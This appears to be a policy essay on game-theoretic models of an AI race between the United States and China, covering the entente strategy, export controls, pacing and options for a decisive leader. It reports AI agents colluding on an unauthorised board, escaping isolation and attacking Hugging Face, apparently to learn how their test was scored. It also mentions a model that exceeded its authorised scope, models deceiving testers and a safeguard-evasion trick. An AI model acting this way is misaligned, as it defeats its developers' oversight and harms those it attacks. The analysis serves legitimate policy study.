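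One surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because if it took more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

This result does not rule out letting rivals inspect each other's work, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Seeing a rival's progress is therefore useful when the two sides have an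 agreement to protect, even though it is dangerous when they can only respond by speeding up.

### A worked example

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that somebody always builds the AI, but states can also hold back, and a simpler game includes that option. Its payoffs are illustrative, not measured. A sole leader gets 1, each state gets 0.7 if both hold back, a follower gets 0.2, and everyone gets 0 in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win, so each state's expected payoff is 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2.

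| What happens | Payoff to the state | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | p = 0.5, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both hold back | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 − p) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0.2 × (1 − q) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

With the lower risks, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 0.90 against 0.70 if the rival holds back, and 0.48 against 0.18 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.48 each, when they could have had 0.70 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher risks, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back, because 0.70 is more than 0.60. This is a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at q = 0.3, where racing alone and shared restraint have equal payoffs.

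Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when 0.6 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2 × (1 − q), which happens when p exceeds (2 + q) ÷ 3. If q is 0.4, p has to be above 0.8. A state would then rather let its rival win than join the race, and shared restraint is the only stable outcome. If p is above 0.8 but q is only 0.1, the game is chicken, in which each state wants to race alone and neither wants a mutual race.

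If a second racer adds no danger, so that p equals q, mutual racing is an equilibrium unless catastrophe is certain. Officials who say that the other side will build advanced AI anyway are in effect assuming that joining the race adds no danger. They may be right, but they need to show that their own programme would not make the other side's more reckless.

Holding back in a trust dilemma still requires some trust. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 per cent likely to do the same. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the threshold falls to 13 per cent. The more dangerous the technology looks, the less trust the two sides need in order to hold back. A safety breakthrough could therefore restart a race. If engineers cut q from 0.4 to 0.2, the payoff from racing alone would be 0.80 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

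### The same switch in other models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, finds the same switch with different payoffs. In its model, coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and a rushed AGI lowers each country's payoff by c. A careful country beats a rushing one with probability x, which is below 0.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 1, B is 0.2 and x is 0.25, a country gains 0.2, before subtracting c, by rushing against a careful rival, so restraint is stable if c is above 0.2. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still bears that loss and is less likely to come first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding accumulating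 risks to its model could create conditions for cooperation.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race that unfolds over time, the equilibrium depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are, and when the risk is high only pacing is. They modelled firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model faster safety research favours restraint, because a firm that pauses can safely resume sooner. This is the opposite of the corollary above. Safety research probably encourages restraint when both sides expect its results soon, but encourages racing once one side thinks it has solved the problem.

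*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the opposing case. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Pausing always lowers a state's security if the rival carries on, so both states race and reduce safety to the minimum. The paper leaves misalignment out of the formula on the ground that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Frightened governments may think this way, but the prisoner's dilemma results from leaving out the potential catastrophe of misalignment.

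How bad the catastrophe would be matters as much as how likely it is. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes a popular claim that rivals could agree to stop only if the probability of doom were well above 50 per cent. That would be true if doom were only as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent probability is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. In the worked example, valuing catastrophe at −2 instead of 0 would lower the threshold for q from 0.3 to 0.1. One commenter replied that a leader might value victory very highly, for instance if he expected superintelligence to save him from dying of old age.

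### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence from two premises that advocates of racing need. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.

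They argue that a rival that believed this would see the leading project as a threat to its existence, and so have reason to steal the results or attack the data centres before the project finished. The better the project's defences against spies, the more tempting an attack becomes. The leader could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but this is unlikely to work with data centres of that size. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.

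Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the premises of the race make it both more likely and more serious. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the armed forces of the state that built it, and a leap sudden enough to be decisive would leave engineers little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would endanger the democracy that American advocates of the race want to defend.

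They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If the column player's payoff is listed first, their sample payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do so, which is why they say verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The physicist Max Tegmark has made a related case against the entente strategy.

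The argument holds for a state that wants only to survive. If a sole leader gets no more than it would under shared restraint, any risk of losing control makes racing alone the worse choice. But a government may also want dominance for its own sake, as the American plan of 2025 suggests. Such a government has to consider how large the risk is, which Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate. Even a state that cares only about survival might doubt that restraint will last and prefer to secure dominance while it is ahead.

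One example shows how much the decision to build depends on the rival. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. Inspectors could change that decision only by lowering the chance that China builds to below 10 per cent.

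### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) looks for conditions under which a state would pause for selfish reasons. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1. A catastrophe costs each state C, which can be larger than 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than it wants to win.

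Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low. The formulas then imply that only racing is stable if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds.

In an unequal race, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which does not happen in the worked example. This occurs for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 when the lead is slightly bigger than the boost the laggard would get from racing. The leader will probably win anyway, so it loses little by taking care, while the laggard has little chance unless it takes risks. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It suggests that a comfortable American lead would be a reason for the United States to slow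 down, although American politicians usually treat the lead as something they can keep only by hurrying. It also means that China might keep racing if the United States slowed down.

The model's main weakness is an assumption in the appendix that when both states pause, one of them still wins the race, with no risk of disaster. "Pausing" in the model is therefore closer to careful development than to a moratorium, under which nobody would win, so the model supports the ban in the paper's title less directly than it seems to. The authors also assume that both governments consider catastrophe equally bad, which they list among the assumptions to relax in later work.

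They argue that governments are coming to see the danger of losing control as greater, and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers and the public have probably become more worried. But Trump has since revoked that order and plays down the danger, so in Washington, at least, the people who would have to decide on a moratorium now take the danger less seriously.

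### What is known about the risk

The 15 per cent comes from the authors' reading of expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a comparable disaster. An earlier survey gave a 31 per cent chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes, a much broader category. These surveys record opinions about something that has never happened, and a single overall figure is not enough to determine both p and q.

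The heads of the laboratories give similar estimates of the risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more, while Altman calls it "not zero" and Hassabis calls it probably non-negligible. Some modellers assume a much higher risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how long a verified pause could last, uses both 75 and 25 per cent, but labels them scenario inputs.

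These figures are compatible with either game. Under the rule in the LessWrong post, a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe makes the race a trust dilemma if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. At 5 per cent, it must be at least 19 times as bad. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss of all future generations will easily accept either ratio, but a security official who considers extinction about as bad as conquest by a rival will accept neither.

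The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence from real systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main goal was to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company identified its agents as the likely culprits on 20 July.

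The agents worked together on an aim that OpenAI, their developer, had not intended, and OpenAI took a week to find out. That should raise estimates of how often misalignment will occur. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were more likely to break into things than agents doing office work.

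In "Path to Astra", published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That rating measures how much damage a model could do, not how likely people are to lose control of it. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision is more relevant to loss of control, and because a company loses money when it holds back a product, it is better evidence of real concern than an executive naming a percentage in an interview.

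### Governments that disagree about the risk

Most of these models give both players the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that American officials believe p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, while Chinese officials believe p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, and that both accept the payoffs in the worked example. The United States will race whatever China does. China would hold back if the United States did, but it can see that the United States will race, so it races too, because its expected payoff is 0.30 if it races and 0.12 if it holds back. Both countries end up in a race that China thinks has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The same happens with the roles reversed, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race.

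Inspections alone would not solve this. Two governments worried about losing control need inspectors mainly for reassurance, because neither wants to cheat. An optimistic government does want to cheat, so an agreement with it also needs a threat of retaliation that outweighs what it would gain. The worried government would accept intrusive inspections and share its safety research freely, since an accident anywhere could ruin it. The optimistic one would see the inspections as espionage and sharing the research as helping a competitor. If its rival were behind, it would also suspect that a proposed pause was a trick to let the rival catch up. Each government is reasoning correctly from its own estimate of the risk, so diplomats may need to discuss that risk before they can make progress on the terms of a treaty.

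Two governments can race even if both are worried. If each believes q is 0.4 but thinks the other believes it is 0.1, each expects the other to race and so races too. Abraham and colleagues therefore say coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each side knows the risk and knows that the other knows it. Speeches do little to create common knowledge, because a government that is behind has reason to exaggerate its fears and one that is ahead has reason to play them down. Evidence that both sides can examine helps more. An incident like the one at Hugging Face is useful because an outside evaluator published its findings, so Chinese officials do not have to take OpenAI's word for what happened, though they do have to trust an American evaluator.

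## The entente strategy: a democratic coalition racing for a lead

A government that expects its rival to race whatever happens may conclude that the safest course is to win by a wide margin. The entente strategy is a plan for democracies to do this together. Amodei popularised the name in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI might do in medicine and economic development. He suggests that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries, scale up quickly and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would share the benefits with more and more countries that supported its aims, until even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

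Aschenbrenner had argued for a more military approach four months earlier in "Situational Awareness". He extrapolated trends in computing power and research to predict AGI by about 2027, after which AI systems could do the research themselves and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He expected the US government to take over the work and include close allies in the project. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal in which China accepted limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States shared some of the peaceful benefits and stayed out of China's affairs. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI, so he stands to profit if people follow his advice.

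In December 2024, Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, proposed a more defensive version of the strategy with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny. Their Hoover Institution paper, "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts", starts from the worst things a hostile state could do with AI. They wanted the government to assess those dangers itself rather than rely on companies, and to prepare defences with allies while keeping the democratic side ahead. Schmidt and Matheny had both worked on the 2021 commission that officially advised the United States to seek a lead in AI.

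### From chips to a coalition

The strategy needs a coalition partly because no country makes advanced chips alone. American firms design most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the circuits, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and jointly deny both to adversaries.

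The export controls work because ASML has no real competitor for its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and cannot sell them to China. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that without these machines Chinese chipmakers cannot produce enough good chips to challenge the American lead. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the opposing view that strict controls push others to develop competing technologies that may prove better. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and is still far behind. This reply is good for the next few years, which are the ones that matter if powerful AI is close, but weaker for the 2030s.

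China can also withhold supplies the coalition needs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Beijing can restrict exports of the rare earths used in guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The coalition therefore has to secure much more than chips before it can tighten controls without fear of retaliation.

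Scaling quickly is the step that has gone best. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Microsoft's spending was about four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly rate. Four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

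Amodei illustrates military superiority by imagining a data centre of 100 million AI "geniuses", with ten million each working on strategy, making drones, weapons research and other tasks. He thinks a war between a nation with such a system and one three years behind could be like Marines from the Second World War fighting medieval swordsmen. But three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Anthropic also says that a state can, within weeks, field a new capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms. That is believable for software flaws, but drones also need minerals and factories, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*.

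The last step is to offer other countries membership. Members would get chips, faster access to AI-developed medicines, shared intelligence and joint defence. In return, they would adopt common safety rules and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Amodei would start with democracies, then admit less natural allies that meet the standards. He hopes that the whole world eventually joins, which would require Beijing to change how it governs.

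In 2024 Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is less encouraging than he probably intended, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition can cut off a misbehaving member's access to models it provides over the internet, but it cannot easily take back chips it has supplied.

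### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects AI that can transform economies and armies to exist by 2028, and its paper describes two versions of that year.

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory releases a model with striking new abilities, China won't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, allies want to join the winning side, and the United States has the leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

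In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and adequate models in poorer countries. American and Chinese companies are closely matched and release models without proper testing, and governments are reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

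Anthropic's two scenarios leave out the outcomes that would most weaken the case for the policy. Neither shows tight controls failing because Chinese engineers find a way around them, or succeeding but leading China to retaliate against Taiwan or the rare-earth trade. Both also omit a loss of control over an AI system, though Anthropic warns about that danger elsewhere.

Anthropic sells frontier models, so it also has money at stake. The paper recommends cutting Chinese laboratories off from American chips, punishing those that copy American models and promoting American AI abroad, and each step would hurt Anthropic's cheaper competitors or help its own sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to go public, has had two profitable quarters in a row and has described a potential market of $30 trillion. The paper's arguments may still be right,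 and some of Amodei's other proposals, such as government power to block a dangerous model, could cost the company a great deal. But its figures need checking against sources that do not sell AI.

### How large the lead is

In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, while acknowledging that such estimates are uncertain. Brookings sees a clear American lead across many benchmarks. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites an institute that found Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese counterpart, down from a gap in double figures. A percentage lead on a leaderboard doesn't translate into months, and neither measure shows which country has better cyber weapons or more factory robots. None of these sources claims that the American lead in models is now as long as two years.

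The lead in chips is much larger. According to an analysis of company roadmaps cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This percentage can fall without Huawei making less, if Nvidia's output grows faster. The comparison omits other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design. It also measures annual production rather than the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, which also use Nvidia chips. Anthropic cites another study which estimates that the United States as a whole would have about 11 times as much compute as China if Washington tightens its restrictions.

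An advantage in chips can be roughly converted into a lead in time. Suppose every laboratory uses its compute equally well, and more chips and better methods multiply each one's effective compute by a factor g every year. A country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute then needs elevenfold growth to reach the leader's present level, which takes log 11 ÷ log g years. The lead is one year if g is 11 and two years if g is 3.3, which matches the one-to-two-year range in Anthropic's first scenario. If AI systems speed up research so much that g rises to 100, the same advantage in chips gives a lead of only about six months.

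The calculation assumes that both sides know the same methods. Anthropic expects their methods to diverge, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods sooner, and its models will increasingly do that research. A chip advantage would then compound, as long as the methods stay secret.

### How it leaks

If compute matters as much as Anthropic says, something else must explain why China, with so little of it, is only months behind. One possibility is that following is easier than leading, because a laboratory that knows something can be done avoids many failed experiments. Anthropic thinks the main reason is that American technology leaks.

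Some of the leakage to China involves chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips without importing them. The *Financial Times*, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to cover remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department's November licensing rule for five countries is aimed at the same problem. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds expect a policy somewhere between robust enforcement and a more transactional approach to China.

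Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do it legitimately when they use their own large model to train a smaller one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies, collecting the answers in bulk and training on them, which gets them close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency made the same accusation in a joint advisory in September, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

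Theft could do more damage, because a spy who copies a model gets all of its abilities, including those the company never offered to customers. Aschenbrenner worried even more about stolen methods, which he thought could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Export controls help only a little, by limiting the chips a thief can use to run what he has stolen.

Open publication is the oldest way knowledge leaks to rivals. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. American laboratories have since become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the size or training method of GPT-4. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and much of the method behind it. A coalition could stop its researchers from publishing, but this would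 also slow its own scientists, who benefit from one another's papers.

### Spending the lead on safety

Advocates who worry about loss of control value the lead mainly for the time it gives them. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to find out why a model is deceiving its testers, which a two-month lead would not allow. This was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a wide lead.

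They also think safety depends partly on which country is ahead. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results concern misuse by customers and are not evidence about whether Chinese or American engineers would be better at controlling a system that pursued its own aims.

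While the leading country spends time on testing, its rival catches up, so its government cannot use the whole lead for both caution and military superiority. American laboratories also compete with one another as well as with China. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals but three weeks ahead of another American company will still feel that it has no time for caution.

### Pacing with export controls

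In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argues that it should slow down. He writes that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He fears that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet using a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

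The three steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order. In the first, outside evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access to a company so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, including on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as they could verify those governments' compliance.

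Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". Until then, according to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, or those projects would pull ahead. He therefore combined the slowdown with measures to hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, lists a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and a crackdown on smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Amodei thought these measures could widen the American lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's reprint of a Chinese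 newspaper article.

The dates do not fit together well. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own rule the coalition can slow down only by the length of its lead. Anthropic estimated that lead at several months in May. A lead of 12 to 24 months is the figure for 2028, but he fears a dangerous swarm in 2027. Closing off rented chips and fraudulent accounts would work faster than waiting for Chinese chip factories to fall behind, and that may be enough. Distillation also helps his case, because if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models as much as Anthropic claims, they will slow down too when those models improve more slowly.

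Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still argued that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

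The chip controls are in tension with the diplomacy. A government can bargain with a restriction that it is willing to lift, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place, so China would be agreeing to limit itself in exchange for something other than chips. Chinese commentators quickly called this a contradiction. The position is coherent if one thinks that China fears an accident enough to cooperate anyway. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks of the size Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond any one coalition, and calls for a United Nations process on verification.

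### Tegmark's "entente delusion"

Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered "Machines of Loving Grace" within weeks in "The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion". He calls the entente strategy a suicide race. Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, both sides lose if either finishes, because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. He thought researchers were closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so a coalition that won would be the first to hand over power to a machine.

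He proposed that the American and Chinese governments each ban their own companies from building AI they cannot control, as both governments ban unsafe medicines, while encouraging AI tools that people can control. Each would do this for its own protection, without needing to trust the other, and both would then press the rest of the world to follow.

The best reply is in Amodei's November essay. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. If so, it matters a lot who builds it first and how much time they have. Tegmark's proposal also requires both governments to share his view of the danger, and Washington currently does not.

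Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he and Tegmark agree on what should happen if control is impossible but disagree about whether it is. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the pacing plan, complains that Amodei asserts that control is possible more than he argues for it, and considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. The Hugging Face attack supports Tegmark's view, because the agents belonged to one of the leading companies in the leading country, where the strategy expects developers to be careful. Outsiders could put more trust in Anthropic's promise to stop if the company said in advance which test results would make it stop.

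### "Against racing to AGI"

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader case in "Against racing to AGI" (2025). They dispute the claim that speeding up to build AGI before its competitors is in a powerful state's own interest, and their argument doesn't depend on the state caring about anyone else's welfare. They argue that racing would make catastrophes more likely, including nuclear ones, and would leave safety researchers too little time to be effective. The benefits of winning may also be smaller than racers think, since winning might not let a state dominate the losers. In their view, cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits with much less risk.

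A defender of the entente can reply that the strategy no longer requires developing AI as fast as possible, because a coalition can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival, which lets it develop its own AI more carefully. Amodei's two pacing essays in effect make this argument. It answers the point about safety research fairly well but doesn't remove the nuclear danger, because a rival that is losing for lack of chips may be as desperate as one that is losing because the leader builds faster. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

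Defenders also say that the lead makes cooperation possible. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead, and Anthropic thinks that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. The nuclear precedent suggests the opposite, because the side that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. It agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, once it had roughly caught up.

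## What a state could do with a decisive lead

Advocates of racing have written far more about how to win than about what to do next. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead on safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that he never made clear how this would work. He seems to assume that China would not attack while it was losing, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

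A state with a decisive lead could disarm its rivals, stop anyone else from building similarly advanced AI, trade its advantage for an agreement, use its lead time to make its AI safer, or try to stay ahead. All of these options depend on the state controlling its own AI.

### Disarming or subordinating rivals

The leading state would use its AI to disable the rival's nuclear forces, or convince the rival that it could, and then dictate terms. The rival could hide and disperse its weapons or prepare to launch them faster. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to order retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Trying to disarm a rival could therefore make accidental war more likely long before the attempt succeeded.

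The outcome would be stable only if the leader destroyed nearly all the rival's weapons in one attempt and then kept it from rebuilding them. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could manage such an attack, because nobody can rehearse it and the defender has many countermeasures. If the leader built a perfect missile defence, for example, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, has failed to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

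A superintelligence might find a method of attack that no human can foresee. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, the rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere rather than race for it, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That gives the weaker side good reason to worry, but a leading state planning an attack would have to risk its own cities on a method that nobody can yet describe.

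The leading state might pursue a more limited aim, dominating trade, technology and smaller countries while leaving its rival's weapons alone. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse demands that affected its vital interests.

### A monopoly that polices other projects

The leader could instead leave other governments in place but prevent them from building comparable AI. It might begin by denying them chips and inspecting their data centres, and resort to sabotage or bombing if they refused to stop. Rivals would hide their projects, protect them underground or try to steal the leader's model.

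The monopoly would last only as long as the leader could detect every serious project and was willing to use force against a great power. Detection would get harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computing centres, and finally ordinary businesses.

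General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, proposed a monopoly of this kind in January 1946. He wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country it was not firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that started. President Truman did not follow this advice. The United States had few bombs and knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

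States have used force against weaker countries' nuclear programmes, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. That programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

### Bargaining from strength

In the last step of the entente strategy, the leader offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on their own AI. A rival will compare this offer with what it could get by waiting, so it has little reason to accept a permanent limit if it expects to catch up within a year. If it expects never to catch up, it still has to judge whether the leader will honour the bargain once the rival has closed its own programme.

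A bigger lead makes the rival more pessimistic about catching up, but it also leaves the leader freer to break its promises. The leader could reassure the rival by delivering some benefits first, especially ones it cannot easily take back, such as chips in the rival's own data centres, though those chips would also help the rival cheat. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments, but no government has tried this.

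### The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

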